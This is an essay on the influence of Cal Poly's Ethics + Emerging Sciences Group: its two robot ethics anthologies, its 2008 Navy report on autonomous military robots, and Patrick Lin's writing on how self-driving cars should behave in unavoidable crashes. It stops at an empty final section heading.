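# The influence of Cal Poly's Ethics + Emerging Sciences Group on robot and AI ethics

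## The group and its robot ethics anthologies

The Ethics + Emerging Sciences Group is a small team of philosophers at California Polytechnic State University (Cal Poly) in San Luis Obispo. Patrick Lin, a philosophy professor, has directed it since 2007. Its members write about the moral, legal and social problems that come with new technologies. In robotics and AI they are known mainly for a 2008 report to the US Navy on autonomous military robots, for articles on how self-driving cars should behave in a crash, and for two edited books, *Robot Ethics* (2012) and *Robot Ethics 2.0* (2017).

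The group began with the ethics of nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules. It was earlier called the Nanoethics Group, and Lin's first anthologies, in 2007 and 2008, were on that subject. According to Mustang News, Cal Poly's student newspaper, interest in military robots grew during the Iraq War, and Lin then began working with Keith Abney, a philosophy lecturer at Cal Poly, and George Bekey, an engineer retired from the University of Southern California (USC). Bekey had a standing in robotics that the philosophers lacked. Ballon and Yortsos write in a memorial tribute for the National Academy of Engineering that he helped build a four-legged walking machine in 1966 and was founding editor of the journal *Autonomous Robots*. He taught part-time at Cal Poly after retiring, according to USC, and died in October 2024 at age 96.

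Ryan Jenkins, a philosopher who works on military ethics and driverless cars, joined the Ethics + Emerging Sciences Group in 2015 and is now its associate director. The group, which calls itself a non-partisan think tank, lists 23 people: Lin, Jenkins, Abney, eleven fellows, and nine external fellows.

Grants pay for much of the work. Cal Poly's faculty page *Patrick Lin* lists National Science Foundation grants for nanotechnology and human enhancement (2006–2009), cyberwarfare (2013–2017), autonomous vehicles (2015–2017) and predictive policing (2019–2022), and awards from the Greenwall Foundation, Sony and Stanford's engineering school. The known sums are modest. Kahmann, also in the student newspaper, reported an Office of Naval Research grant of about $90,000 over 2007–2009 for the military robots work. Lloyd, in the university magazine profile *Patrick Lin*, mentions $500,000 from the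 National Science Foundation, shared with colleagues, for the cyberwarfare project.

The Ethics + Emerging Sciences Group usually produces a long report, which its members then rework into book chapters, press articles and briefings. Eight of the eleven selected reports on its website list a funder, and five of those list the National Science Foundation. Jenkins told the student paper that the group was "like Switzerland, completely neutral". That may be a fair description of its conclusions, but it is less convincing as a description of its topics, because a sponsor who pays for a report on military robots has helped choose the topic.

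The group's recent projects have moved somewhat away from the subjects it became known for. A National Science Foundation (NSF) grant for 2022–2026 covers "AI kitchens and robot cooks", with workshops at Cal Poly, in Prague and at the Vatican, and a fourth scheduled for Singapore in May 2026. Another NSF grant funded a 2024 report on cyberattacks in outer space. Defence work also continues. According to CETE-P, a research centre in Prague, Lin is a senior investigator on a 2024–2026 US Department of Defense project about assessing the risks of military AI.

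### Neighbouring fields, and what counts as influence

Robot ethics is the study of the moral, legal and social questions that arise from building and using robots. Machine ethics is the narrower project of building machines that make morally acceptable decisions themselves. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, similarly distinguishes between AI systems as tools that people make and use and AI systems as subjects with an ethics of their own. AI safety is research on preventing AI systems from causing serious harm, including harm their makers did not intend. AI alignment is the part of AI safety that aims to make AI systems pursue what people intend or value. The group has worked mostly on robot ethics, but also regularly on machine ethics.

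Influence on fields like these is hard to measure. Citations and course lists show that scholars know a work and think students should know it, but not that they agree with it. Surveys and anthologies are often cited simply because they are a convenient way to point readers to a topic. The group also gets plenty of press coverage (its news page for 2025 includes *Wired*, *Vanity Fair* and *Scientific American*). This shows that reporters call the group, but it cannot show that anyone in a ministry or a car company acted differently afterwards.

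The best evidence of the group's influence would be a rule, technical standard or design decision whose authors credit the group's work, or whose wording follows it too closely for chance. Such evidence is scarce for advisers of any sort, partly because companies rarely publish the advice they take, so its absence does not prove that the advice had no effect. Lin's faculty page lists talks at Google, Tesla and Apple, and one at a United Nations expert meeting on autonomous weapons in April 2015. These listings show that he was invited to speak, but not whether his hosts acted on what he said.

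The university's own publicity makes larger claims. *Early Detection Systems for Technology Ethics* (2021), an article by the Cal Poly College of Liberal Arts, called the group "the largest cluster of technology ethicists in North America", but put its core at six to eight researchers and limited the comparison to people with expertise in both theoretical and applied ethics. Tanner's *Sleepwalking Into Our Future*, in the university's magazine, repeated the claim but limited it to ethicists "grounded in philosophy or moral theory". The 2021 article gives no figures for any other university, and the ranking depends on who counts as a technology ethicist. In the same article, Lin said it was "not an exaggeration" to say the group had launched "thousands of careers in technology ethics", but no count is given. Neither claim is independent evidence, since both come from the college itself.

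### *Robot Ethics* (2012)

Lin, Abney and Bekey, who edited the first anthology, trace the literature back for decades in their preface and do not present themselves as founders of the subject. Their only complaint in the preface, which Lin (2011) reproduced in full in *Robot ethics book released by MIT Press*, is that the literature is scattered across books, journals, media articles and websites. They wanted to put expert opinion "all in one location", in a form that students, policymakers and industry could read without much background.

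The group could draw on existing work in robot ethics. In *Moral Machines* (2008), Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen argued for "functional morality". According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, this is a modest standard on which a machine is a moral agent if it monitors and adjusts its behaviour in light of the harm it may do, whether or not it is conscious. They sorted the research into top-down attempts to program an ethical theory, bottom-up attempts to let a machine learn or evolve good conduct, and hybrids of the two. Gianmarco Veruggio, an Italian roboticist, had coined the word "roboethics" in the early 2000s. Robert Sparrow's "Turing triage test", a proposed test of whether a machine could be a person, dates from 2004, and Jason Borenstein and Yvette Pearson's paper on robot caregivers from 2010, according to the contents of *Machine ethics and robot ethics*, a separate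 collection of papers. All of these people wrote for the Cal Poly volume, most of them on the same subjects as before.

The editors arranged the book's 22 chapters in eight parts. They wrote the three introductory chapters, and Abney wrote the last chapter with Veruggio. Outsiders wrote the rest; counting Veruggio, the book has 24 outside contributors. After the introduction come parts on design and programming, the military, law, psychology and sex, medicine and care, and rights, followed by the epilogue. The parts are organized more by where robots are used, or soon might be, than by a theory of what is wrong with them. The editors had a more abstract scheme available. In *Robot Ethics* (2011), a short preview of a journal survey he wrote with Abney and Bekey, Lin sorts the same problems into safety and errors, law and ethics, and social impact.

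Arrangements of this kind can matter more than they seem to. The reviewer of *Moral Machines* observed that frameworks deserve attention early in a field's development because "their salience can exert powerful influence on later work". The arguments in the 2012 anthology belong to its contributors. If the anthology set an agenda, it probably did so by fixing a list of topics that a course or a conference could adopt.

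Ryan Calo, a legal scholar, argues in his chapter, for example, that robots affect privacy in three ways. In a summary that the Lifeboat Foundation reposted, he takes them in order of difficulty. First, robots increase the capacity for surveillance because they can go places and see things that people cannot. Second, they open new points of access to the home. Researchers had already shown that attackers could hack some household robots remotely and reach their video and audio, and governments could obtain the same data through the proper legal process. Both problems have familiar remedies, such as limits on police use and consumer protection law that requires adequate security.

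The remaining problem is what Calo calls social meaning. People react to humanlike machines as though someone were present, so a robot in the room can interrupt solitude, which is one of the things privacy protects. People also reveal more about themselves in how they treat such machines than in how they treat a washing machine, and a record of someone's dealings with a social robot could be as intimate as a therapist's notes. In the abstract accompanying the republication of *Robots and Privacy* in a later collection, Calo concedes that some of these harms would be hard to redress under current privacy law. The argument about social meaning is the most original part of the chapter, since any networked camera raises the other two worries. It also applies beyond robots, because a chatbot with no body can collect the same confidences.

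In their chapter on care, Noel and Amanda Sharkey (2012) assume that carers have a duty to keep people safe and weigh it against rights to privacy, personal liberty and social contact, with the balance depending on the person's age and mental faculties. For example, a robot minding a toddler has to identify which activities are dangerous. If it mistakes safe activities for dangerous ones, it keeps the child safe but confines them unnecessarily. The Sharkeys also fear that robots will replace human visitors, and they are cautious about the reported benefits of robot pets because those benefits depend on what else was available.

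### *Robot Ethics 2.0* (2017)

The sequel, with Jenkins replacing Bekey as editor, has 24 chapters in four parts: moral and legal responsibility, trust between humans and robots, applications "from love to war", and the future of AI and robotics. The main change, which Oxford University Press announced in its description of the book, is that autonomous cars replace military robots as the central case. The first four chapters are about cars, which appear in no chapter title of the 2012 book. War had its own part in 2012, but only one chapter in the sequel has "military" in its title. The final part includes a chapter by Steve Petersen on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

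The publisher also promised "new voices" beyond "the usual suspects", and the editors kept that promise almost entirely. Apart from Abney and Bekey, only two of the 2012 contributors came back, Borenstein and Petersen. Wallach, Allen, Calo, Sparrow and both Sharkeys are absent. Some of the newcomers already had ties to returning contributors. Ayanna Howard had taken one of her first graduate robotics classes from Bekey, and she wrote with Borenstein and Alan Wagner on whether children and parents trust medical robots too much. Anđelić (2017), in the review *Robot Ethics 2.0*, reports the editors' reasons for a second volume so soon: public campaigns against killer robots in 2013 and against sex robots in 2015, the arrival of self-driving vehicles, and the Dallas police's use of a robot to deliver a bomb that killed a suspect.

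The new book also discusses care robots, far more favourably than the earlier one. Darian Meacham and Matthew Studley ask whether a robot can care. The usual answer is no, because caring for someone involves an emotional relation, which requires inner emotional states, and robots have none. On this view, a patient who feels cared for by a robot is being deceived.

In the conference paper *Care is in the Air*, an earlier version of the chapter, Meacham and Studley locate care in expressive movement rather than inner states: behaviour that shows attention to a person's vulnerability, responds to it appropriately, and gives that person reason to expect such behaviour to continue. They argue that access to an inner life cannot be what makes a relation caring, because people care for each other without direct access to each other's feelings. People also have caring relations with some animals,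 which do not reflect on their own states. Meacham and Studley see no reason in principle why a robot could not behave in a caring way.

Meacham and Studley then respond to the objection that care looks to the future, while a robot has no sense of time. They reply that reliable behaviour gives the patient all the future orientation the relation needs. Another objection is that care involves responsibility, and it seems that only a being with some concern for its own existence can be held responsible, because only such a being is open to sanction. They admit that this is a serious problem for their view, so they drop responsibility from the requirements and argue that a reasonable expectation of continued care can take its place. They answer the charge of deception by saying that the relation is real even if the robot is unaware of it, and that human nurses put on feelings as part of the job.

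The argument is ingenious, but the fact that inner states are hidden is not enough to show that they do not matter. A friend's sincerity is also hidden, yet people mind very much when they discover that it was never there. The reply on responsibility is weaker still, because expecting good care does not help once the care has failed and somebody has to answer for it. The published chapter, *Could a Robot Care?* (2017), includes the qualification that people's interactions with robots may feel similar to those with humans, but the evidence suggests that they are not neurologically equivalent and differ in intensity.

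In another chapter, *Liability Law for Present and Future Robotics Technology*, White and Baum (2017) consider who is liable for the failure. They argue that existing liability law, or minor variations on it, can handle current and near-future robots. They expect serious difficulty only if robots come to merit legal personhood, and so could be liable themselves, or become able to cause a global catastrophe. A hospital's care robot is far from meeting either condition.

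### How widely used are the books?

Admirers often call the anthologies "widely used", a description that reviews partly support. In Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the reviewers praised the organisation of *Robot Ethics* (2012) and said that it brought together many of the field's key participants. But they found the part on law disjointed and "a little watered down" because it jumped from military governance to legal concepts to privacy. They also thought David Levy's chapter on robot prostitutes cursory. Levy compares sex robots to vibrators and so misses the one-sided emotional attachment that Matthias Scheutz describes in the preceding chapter. This criticism also applies to the editors, who placed the chapters side by side without having Levy and Scheutz respond to each other.

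Reviewers received the sequel, *Robot Ethics 2.0*, warmly but did not always examine it closely. A review in *The Philosophers' Magazine* called its authors "concerned but not alarmist". Anđelić mostly summarises the chapters, and credits the book with taking up medical and care robots as a new issue, although the 2012 volume had already given them their own part. Alijauskaitė (2022) reviewed the book for the philosophy journal *Erkenntnis* some years after it came out.

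There is less evidence of actual use. PhilArchive, an open repository for philosophy, has counted 3,144 downloads for its entry on Lin, Abney and Jenkins's *Robot Ethics 2.0* (2017) since the entry went up in February 2023. That is a good number for an academic anthology, but it doesn't show how many people read the book, let alone assigned it in a course. Oxford University Press offers no instructor or student resources for it. Individual chapters have circulated on their own. Calo's was republished, and by 2018 roboticists working on privacy were citing it for his three headings.

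Even high citation counts would need careful handling, because the 2011 survey article, the 2012 anthology and a 2022 introduction by the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh all have titles that begin "Robot Ethics". A careless search will credit one with another's citations. Coeckelbergh's short single-author book, also from MIT Press, is now an obvious rival for the same students, and Barrow (2023), in *Robot Ethics*, recommends it as accessible and concise. It is safe to call the two anthologies widely reviewed, but calling them widely used, if that means widely taught, would require evidence from course lists, which the reviews and the download counter don't provide.

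## The 2008 Navy report on autonomous military robots

In 2007 the US Department of Defense published the *Unmanned Systems Roadmap 2007–2032*, a 25-year plan for robotic aircraft, vehicles and vessels. The word "ethics" does not appear in it. Lin, Bekey and Abney (2008) gave this omission as a reason for writing *Autonomous Military Robotics*, their report for the US Office of Naval Research. The closest thing to an ethical concern they found in the roadmap was one sentence acknowledging that some people had raised privacy issues.

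Congress wanted a third of deep-strike aircraft to be unmanned by 2010 and a third of ground combat vehicles by 2015. US forces had already sent more than 5,000 robots to Iraq and Afghanistan, though human operators still fired the weapons on the armed ones. Lin and colleagues considered future machines that would choose to fire without human intervention. They feared that a "rush to market" would leave such weapons with bugs that could kill people.

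*Autonomous Military Robotics: Risk, Ethics, and Design* follows Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, in asking for a robot that behaves better than human soldiers, above all by committing fewer war crimes, rather than one that is morally perfect. The report suggests this might be a low bar. In a US Army survey of troops in Iraq, about 10 per cent of soldiers and Marines reported mistreating a non-combatant when it wasn't necessary, and fewer than half said they would report a comrade for unethical behaviour. A robot feels no anger or fear, and it doesn't need to shoot first to save itself. But the survey covers only humans, so it can't show how often a robot would mistake a civilian for a combatant.

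### Programming a moral robot

A robot is "operationally" moral, in the report's terms, if its designers can foresee the situations it will meet and program the right response to each. The designers and whoever deploys the robot then make all the moral judgements. Lin and colleagues expected this to fail as robots gained autonomy, met conditions nobody had anticipated, and ran software too complex for engineers to predict. Such robots would need to weigh moral considerations themselves, which Wallach and Allen had called "functional" morality. Operational morality may be enough for a robot that only clears mines, but one patrolling a city would need functional morality.

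The report's discussion of how to build functional morality draws, with acknowledgement, on the approaches that Wallach and Allen had classified in *Moral Machines*. In a top-down approach, engineers program an ethical theory into the robot, and every choice of theory causes problems. If the theory is a list of duties, the duties can conflict, and a robot can obey all of them and still do something terrible. Isaac Asimov based many stories on this flaw in his fictional laws of robotics, the first of which would rule out combat robots anyway because it forbids a robot to injure a human being. If the robot must instead bring about the best overall consequences, it has to forecast the effects of every available action on everyone concerned, and it may not finish in time.

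Bottom-up learning, by trial and error, handles variety better, but the trainers still have to decide what to reward. The robot also has no general rule to apply when it meets something unlike its past experience.

Lin and colleagues therefore favoured a hybrid of fixed rules and learning, which would give the robot the character of a good warrior. They took the idea from virtue ethics, the tradition going back to Aristotle that judges character rather than single acts. Virtues depend on one's role, so a military robot should be fierce towards enemies, helpful to allies and reliable in telling them apart. Nobody could yet program a whole character, so they suggested a partial one, for use only in situations it could handle.

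This is more a description of the desired robot than a method for building it, and the report presented it as a matter for long-term planning. Reliably telling friend from enemy is also hardly a virtue in Aristotle's sense, because it is a problem of perception that good character would not solve.

### The laws of war as a stand-in

In the meantime, the report proposed, engineers could program robots to obey the laws of war (the international law governing armed conflict) and the rules of engagement (a military's own orders on when its troops may use force). Lawyers and officers have already written these down, and engineers could use them without settling which moral theory is correct. But this approach relies on top-down rules, which the report had just criticised as too rigid. The report also acknowledged that the rules might be too vague to program.

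Lin and colleagues' best example is the rule to minimise collateral damage, meaning unintended harm to civilians and their property. An officer can give soldiers that order and trust them to know roughly what it means, but a robot may need a number. Suppose a robot estimates that an attack will kill four enemy fighters and three civilians. A rule that civilian deaths must not exceed combatant deaths would allow the attack, but a rule that they must not exceed half of combatant deaths would forbid it, because the limit would be two. Lin and colleagues mentioned both ratios, and the order to "minimise" gives no reason to prefer either.

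They also asked about killing one high-ranking combatant in an attack that would kill five civilians. The attack would be ruled out under both ratios. An officer might still approve it, believing that the combatant's death would shorten the war. For the robot to attack, a programmer would have to count that combatant as at least five ordinary fighters under the first ratio, or ten under the second. Somebody has to choose these numbers, since better engineering will not supply them, and a government that did so would be putting in writing how many civilians it was prepared to kill for each target.

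Even with agreed numbers, a robot would still have to tell combatants from people whom soldiers may not lawfully attack. This task, called target discrimination, is hard when insurgents pose as civilians. It also requires the robot to detect when a fighter has surrendered or is too badly wounded to fight. Noel Sharkey, the British roboticist who later wrote on care robots for the 2012 anthology, gave the example of a child pointing an ice cream cone at a patrol robot. Lin and colleagues imagined a girl chasing a ball towards a robot in a building known to harbour terrorists. They added that a frightened soldier might shoot her too, and that a robot that did no worse than the soldier might be good enough for now. They still ranked discrimination among the most urgent problems in the field.

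The report collects several ways around it:

- Armies could confine combat robots to "kill boxes", areas of heavy fighting from which civilians have presumably fled. This passes the problem to the officer who draws the boundary, and the old and the sick are often the last to leave.
- Robots could target only weapons, as John Canning of the Naval Surface Warfare Center had proposed, and not the people holding them. The robot would still have to recognise a weapon and hit it without hitting its owner, so the authors accepted that this might merely postpone the problem.
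- Robots could carry only non-lethal or less lethal weapons until they had proved reliable. This is the most cautious idea, because it makes mistakes less costly without assuming that they will be rare.

### Responsibility and risk

The authors relied heavily on Peter Asaro, a philosopher and project consultant, in discussing who should answer for an unlawful killing. They began with product liability, under which a manufacturer is negligent if it fails to warn of a known danger or to take proper care over one it should have foreseen. Courts can also divide responsibility, for instance between a bad camera and a badly designed recognition program. More autonomous robots might one day count as "quasi-agents", rather like children, who have some legal standing without full responsibility. The authors saw little sense in punishing the robot itself, since prison and pain mean nothing to it.

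Robert Sparrow, an Australian philosopher, had argued that it is immoral to use autonomous robots in war if nobody, whether programmer, commander or machine, can fairly be held responsible when one commits a war crime. Lin and colleagues replied that a military robot would have a "slave morality", meaning it could choose the means to its goals, and learn better means, but could not choose the goals themselves. They therefore considered the robot a tool, and held that an officer is responsible for his choice of tools unless the programmer or manufacturer was at fault.

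The reply explains whom to blame, but not why that person would deserve it. The authors themselves had argued that nobody can predict with reasonable certainty what a learning robot will learn. An officer can hardly deserve punishment for a crime that nobody could have foreseen, unless the crime was deploying such an unpredictable weapon.

The report also sets out five factors for judging whether a risk is acceptable: whether the people at risk consent, whether their consent is informed, who they are, how serious the harm would be, and how probable it is. The first two matter little in war, because the commander consents to the risk by deploying the robot, and the laws of war give neither enemy soldiers nor civilians a right to know which weapons they face. For each of the other three, the report applies much the same test, that robots should endanger civilians no more than human soldiers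 do. The framework therefore adds little to Arkin's standard except a demand for long and realistic testing before deployment, though the report acknowledges that testing could not catch every fault.

### Objections and the Navy's money

Asaro, Sparrow and Sharkey objected that robots would make wars easier to start, because leaders lose less political support when they risk fewer of their own soldiers. Lin and colleagues answered that whether a war is just depends on conditions such as self-defence and last resort, not on whether robots fight in it. They also thought the objection would count against body armour and battlefield medicine, which save soldiers' lives too and which nobody proposes giving up.

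The first answer misses the point because the critics were predicting how leaders would behave, and a leader who is tempted into an unjust war has already stopped following just-war theory. The comparison with armour is better, but it shows only that saving soldiers' lives can be worth some extra temptation, not that the temptation is small. It may be much larger for a weapon that lets the soldiers stay at home.

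Sharkey also worried that armies might cite the ethicists they consult to justify pressing ahead, a concern that applies to the report itself. The authors replied that outsiders would easily notice this, because they could see how much a military spent on robot ethics and whether it ignored the advice. They conceded that outsiders might notice too late to help the victims. But elsewhere in the report they observe that much work on military robotics is probably secret, which makes ignored advice hard to detect.

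It is unclear whether the funding shaped the report's conclusions. The authors say openly that they wanted to guide research, not "encumber" it, and to head off a public "backlash" that would serve "no one's interests". They refer to "our side" and "our robots", and end by warning that irrational fears or accidents could derail research and national security interests. In the group's press release, *Ethics Report on Autonomous Military Robots Released* (2009), Lin commended the Office of Naval Research for its "foresight".

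However, the project paid Asaro, a critic, as a consultant, and the authors consulted Sharkey and Sparrow and described their objections at some length. They also wrote that it might "simply be immoral" to deploy robots that failed their tests. The money and the fear of a backlash probably changed the answers less than they narrowed the question from whether anyone should build these weapons to how to build them responsibly. A philosopher who already opposed building them was unlikely to seek the grant.

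### Reception and influence

Leo Lewis covered the report for the London *Times* in February 2009. His article, *Military's Killer Robots Must Learn Warrior Code*, mentioned a "Terminator-style scenario" and called the report "the first serious work of its kind on military robot ethics". Gizmodo's *Robots Must Study To Be Warriors, Claim US Navy* repeated the phrase and wrongly named the Office of Naval Research as the author. *The artificial morality of the robot warrior*, on the blog Rough Type, asked whether ethics can be separated from emotion, which was a fair question because the report had counted a lack of emotion among the robot's advantages.

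The claim to be first was wrong. *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots* (2008), by the security writer Bruce Schneier, had drawn attention to Arkin's 117-page report on an "ethical robotic warfighter" more than a year earlier. Moshkina and Arkin had also surveyed roboticists, policymakers, soldiers and the public for the US Army, as they describe in *Lethality and Autonomous Systems*. Lin and colleagues claimed only to have written "one of the first dedicated investigations".

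In its footnotes, *Autonomous Military Robotics* credits Wallach and Allen for much of the discussion of programming, Asaro for the discussion of law, and Arkin for many of the issues in the long list of challenges. Sharkey, Sparrow and Asaro supplied the main objections. The group brought all this together in one free, readable document, and added the proposal for a virtuous warrior robot and the reply to Sparrow. Cal Poly's online repository has recorded 24,336 downloads of the report, and international lawyers cite it in their work on autonomous weapons.

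Officials also knew of the group. Austria's defence ministry published an interview with Bekey, *Robots and Ethics* (2010), and Lin's 2015 biography lists briefings and advice to the US Defense Department, the CIA and the International Committee of the Red Cross. These contacts let the group present its views to officials, but they are not evidence that any policy changed.

Any change would most likely appear in the Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, which it issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. The directive calls for rigorous testing, as Lin and colleagues had, but a military has its own reasons to test weapons, so the resemblance doesn't establish a link. The two documents differ on human control. The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, whereas Lin and colleagues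 expected that the requirement for human eyes on the target would be "morally scrapped" once robots could discriminate as well as people.

Lin's most visible role in diplomacy was speaking at an April 2015 meeting of experts in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon. The German ambassador who chaired the meeting invited him, according to Lin's essay *Do Killer Robots Violate Human Rights?* on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. Lin discussed whether autonomous weapons violate the right to life or the Martens Clause, a principle from 1899 that subjects armed conflict to "the laws of humanity" and the public conscience.

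In his testimony, *The right to life and the Martens Clause* (2015), Lin recast the right to life as a right to human dignity, which critics of autonomous weapons connect with accountability, remedy and respect. He suggested that assigning a responsible person might secure accountability and remedy, but now admitted that this could be unfair to that person. This unfairness is the weak point in the 2008 reply to Sparrow. A robot cannot respect the people it kills, but neither can a bullet, a guided missile or a dog, and armies use all of these lawfully. However, a person chooses where to aim a bullet, and an autonomous weapon takes over that choice, which weakens the comparison.

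Lin took the idea of dignity seriously. He cited a 2006 German ruling that struck down a law allowing the military to shoot down hijacked airliners, partly because the law treated the passengers as objects. He also offered the critics a new argument, that robots might aim so accurately that they would kill a larger share of the people they hit than humanitarian guidelines allow. But he concluded that appeals to dignity and to the Martens Clause needed more work before they could support a ban.

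Sharkey, Asaro and Sparrow, three of the people on whom the Navy report drew, helped to found the International Committee for Robot Arms Control in 2009 to restrict the weapons that the report was meant to guide. The committee and Human Rights Watch both spoke in the opening debate of the 2015 meeting, according to the list of speakers in Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2015 CCW Meeting of Experts* (2015).

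Human Rights Watch (2018) date the international debate from 2013, when a coalition of advocacy groups launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots and began pressing states to discuss autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch belong to that coalition and so have an interest in this account, but the order of events supports it. Informal UN meetings began in 2014, attended by 87 states according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2016), and formal talks followed in 2017. Human Rights Watch also urged governments to put the Martens Clause at the centre of those talks, although Lin had told the same forum three years earlier that the argument from the clause was not ready. The Navy report helped to set the agenda for scholars and journalists, but the campaigners are much more likely to have set it for diplomats.

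### The rules now

There is still no treaty specifically on autonomous weapons. On 21 November 2026, after a week of talks in Geneva, governments agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). Any resulting rules could be legally binding or optional (NPR, *Killer robots*, 2026).

Around 100 countries had wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to a Reuters story in The News International, *'Killer robots'* (2026). Activists told the Associated Press that armies in a few conflicts have already used drones that can strike targets independently. The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 member states can block the negotiators' text.

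## Self-driving cars and the choice of whom to hit

In 2013 Lin began writing about self-driving cars, mainly about what a car should hit when it cannot avoid hitting something. Others had already raised the question. In June 2012 *The Economist* asked whether a driverless car should swerve away from pedestrians if that meant "hitting other vehicles or endangering its occupants" (quoted in Love of All Wisdom's *On the ethics of robots*, 2012). That November the psychologist Gary Marcus described a specific case in the *New Yorker*. A car is crossing a bridge at fifty miles an hour when a school bus carrying forty children strays into its path. If the car swerves, it will go off the bridge and its owner will die. If it brakes, an airbag will protect the owner, but the car will still hit the bus hard enough to kill many of the children. Philosophers discussed the case online within days, including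 on the blog *Reasonable Disagreement*.

Lin's first article on the subject, *The Ethics of Saving Lives With Autonomous Cars Are Far Murkier* (2013), appeared in *Wired* eight months later. It introduced the school bus as "one of the most popular examples", so Lin made no claim to have invented the example. In October 2013 he published *The Ethics of Autonomous Cars* in *The Atlantic*. The copy on the website of Stanford's Center for Internet and Society carries the name of the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, but Lin wrote it and lists it among his own works.

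Noah Goodall, a transport researcher in Virginia, was working on the same problem. In *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, Goodall (2014) adapted Marcus's bus example for engineers and thanked Lin for reading drafts. Lin credited Goodall for several of his cases. They developed the subject so closely together that it is hard to say who influenced whom.

### From the trolley to the car

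Both drew on the trolley problem, a thought experiment developed by the philosophers Philippa Foot and Judith Jarvis Thomson. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people on the track. A bystander can throw a switch to divert it onto a sidetrack, where it will kill one person instead. Many people think the bystander may throw the switch. Yet many of them think it wrong to push a large man onto the track so that his body stops the trolley, although this too would kill one and save five.

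In the *Atlantic* article, Lin offered two distinctions that might explain why the right choice doesn't depend only on how many people die. It may be worse to kill than to let die, and worse to intend a death than only to foresee it. Someone who throws the switch can hope that the person on the sidetrack escapes, whereas pushing the large man saves the others only if the trolley hits him.

In Lin's car scenario, a human driver is about to run over five pedestrians, through malice or inattention. The car's safety system takes control and swerves, killing one pedestrian on the right. Had the system done nothing, the driver would have killed five people and the manufacturer might not have been liable. Because the system intervened, the manufacturer becomes responsible for a death. Lin thought either design was defensible and wanted companies to explain their choice in advance.

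He made the full argument in *Why Ethics Matters for Autonomous Cars* (2016), a chapter in a book on automated driving. Braking or handing control back to the driver won't always avoid the choice of whom to hit. Hard braking can be dangerous on a wet road or with a lorry close behind, and a driver who was reading or napping may need up to 40 seconds to grasp the situation, while a typical emergency allows one or two. Some crashes are also unavoidable. Goodall took the term "inevitable collision state" from robotics to describe a situation in which every possible movement ends in a collision, such as when a car is waiting at a red light with traffic on all sides and a distracted lorry driver coming up behind.

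Lin therefore argued that cars need crash optimisation as well as crash avoidance, meaning programming that picks the least bad collision when one is unavoidable. If the aim is to protect the car's occupants, the car should hit something light, such as a motorcycle or a child. If the aim is to protect everyone else, it should hit something heavy and well built, such as a Volvo. Under either policy, the programmer has chosen a class of people to bear the harm. Lin, a co-author of the Navy report, compared this to a targeting algorithm in a weapon.

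The comparison to a weapon goes too far in most cases, by Lin's own distinction between intending harm and foreseeing it. A weapon is meant to hit its target, whereas a programmer who makes a car swerve towards a Volvo would usually prefer that it miss. The Volvo driver resembles the large man on the track only when the software uses the Volvo as a cushion to stop the car. Still, the owners of safe cars would bear more than their share of collisions under such a policy, whatever anyone intended.

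Goodall's case of two motorcyclists illustrates this unfairness. A car must hit one of two riders, only one of whom is wearing a helmet. Software that minimises harm will hit the rider with the helmet, who is more likely to survive, and so will penalise people for being careful. Lin added that some riders might then stop wearing helmets. His main point was that anyone who answers that the other rider deserves to be hit for being reckless is making a claim about justice rather than counting injuries.

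### The lost excuse

The most original part of Lin's case is about responsibility. A driver who panics and swerves the wrong way usually isn't prosecuted, because people don't expect good judgment in a split second. A programmer who decides how the car will respond a year or more before the crash doesn't have that excuse.

Lin illustrated this with a case he credited partly to Goodall's *Vehicle Automation and the Duty to Act* (2014). A self-driving car has stopped to let children cross the road. Its sensors detect a pickup truck about to hit it from behind, which would damage the car and perhaps give its owner whiplash. The software turns the car out of the way, as it should in most such cases. The truck drives through the crossing and kills two of the children. Lin wrote that a court could treat this as "premeditated homicide" if the programmer foresaw it, and as "gross negligence" if not.

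The argument shows that programmers have a duty to think more carefully about crashes than drivers do, but the talk of homicide is exaggerated. Road engineers also decide in advance where to put barriers and how fast traffic may go, knowing that some people will die whatever they choose. People don't call them murderers, but expect them to have good reasons and to spread the risk fairly. That is a more useful standard for programmers too.

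### Working out the sums

In Lin's variation on the school bus example, the car is on a narrow road beside a cliff, and the bus carries 28 children and a driver. Driving off the cliff would certainly kill the car's owner. Hitting the bus would put all 30 people at risk, including the owner, and if each has a one in three chance of dying, the expected number of deaths is 10. Someone who cares only about saving the most lives would have the car drive off the cliff as long as each person's chance of dying in the collision is above one in 30.

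Lin then replaced the bus with a car carrying five people, which makes six at risk. "Given the same average odds of death, one in 10", he wrote, the collision would cause 6 × 1/10 = 0.6 expected deaths, fewer than the one death at the cliff, so the car should stay on the road. But he had used odds of one in three for the bus. At those odds, the collision would cause two expected deaths, and the car should go over the cliff.

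The slip is easy to repair. If the chance is one in ten throughout, hitting the bus leads to three expected deaths and hitting the car to 0.6, so the two cases do differ as Lin wanted. But the slip shows how completely the answer depends on an estimate that no car could make reliably in the moment before a crash. The calculation also uses the same chance of dying for everyone in a collision, though people in a car that hits a bus are probably in more danger than people in the bus.

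Lin's main worry was consent. Going off a cliff to spare a busload of children is a sacrifice if the driver chooses it, but not if the car does it without warning the owner, even if it correctly calculates that this will save more lives. He wanted companies to tell buyers about such choices beforehand, and the public too, since people who never ride in these cars may still be hit by them.

In the *Wired* article, Lin had applied the same suspicion of arithmetic to the main selling point of self-driving cars. About 32,000 people a year were dying on American roads. Few would object if the new cars halved that figure by saving 20,000 people and killing 4,000 others who would otherwise have lived. But if the cars saved all 32,000 and killed 31,000 others, Lin doubted that anyone would accept the exchange so quickly, even though it would still save a net 1,000 lives. He then weakened his own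 puzzle by noting that who dies on the road is largely a matter of chance, so nobody has a right that someone else be the victim. Goodall (2014), in *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles*, found a firmer version of the puzzle in Lin's work, in which deaths fall among car occupants but rise among cyclists, so that one group becomes safer by putting another in more danger.

### Who took it up

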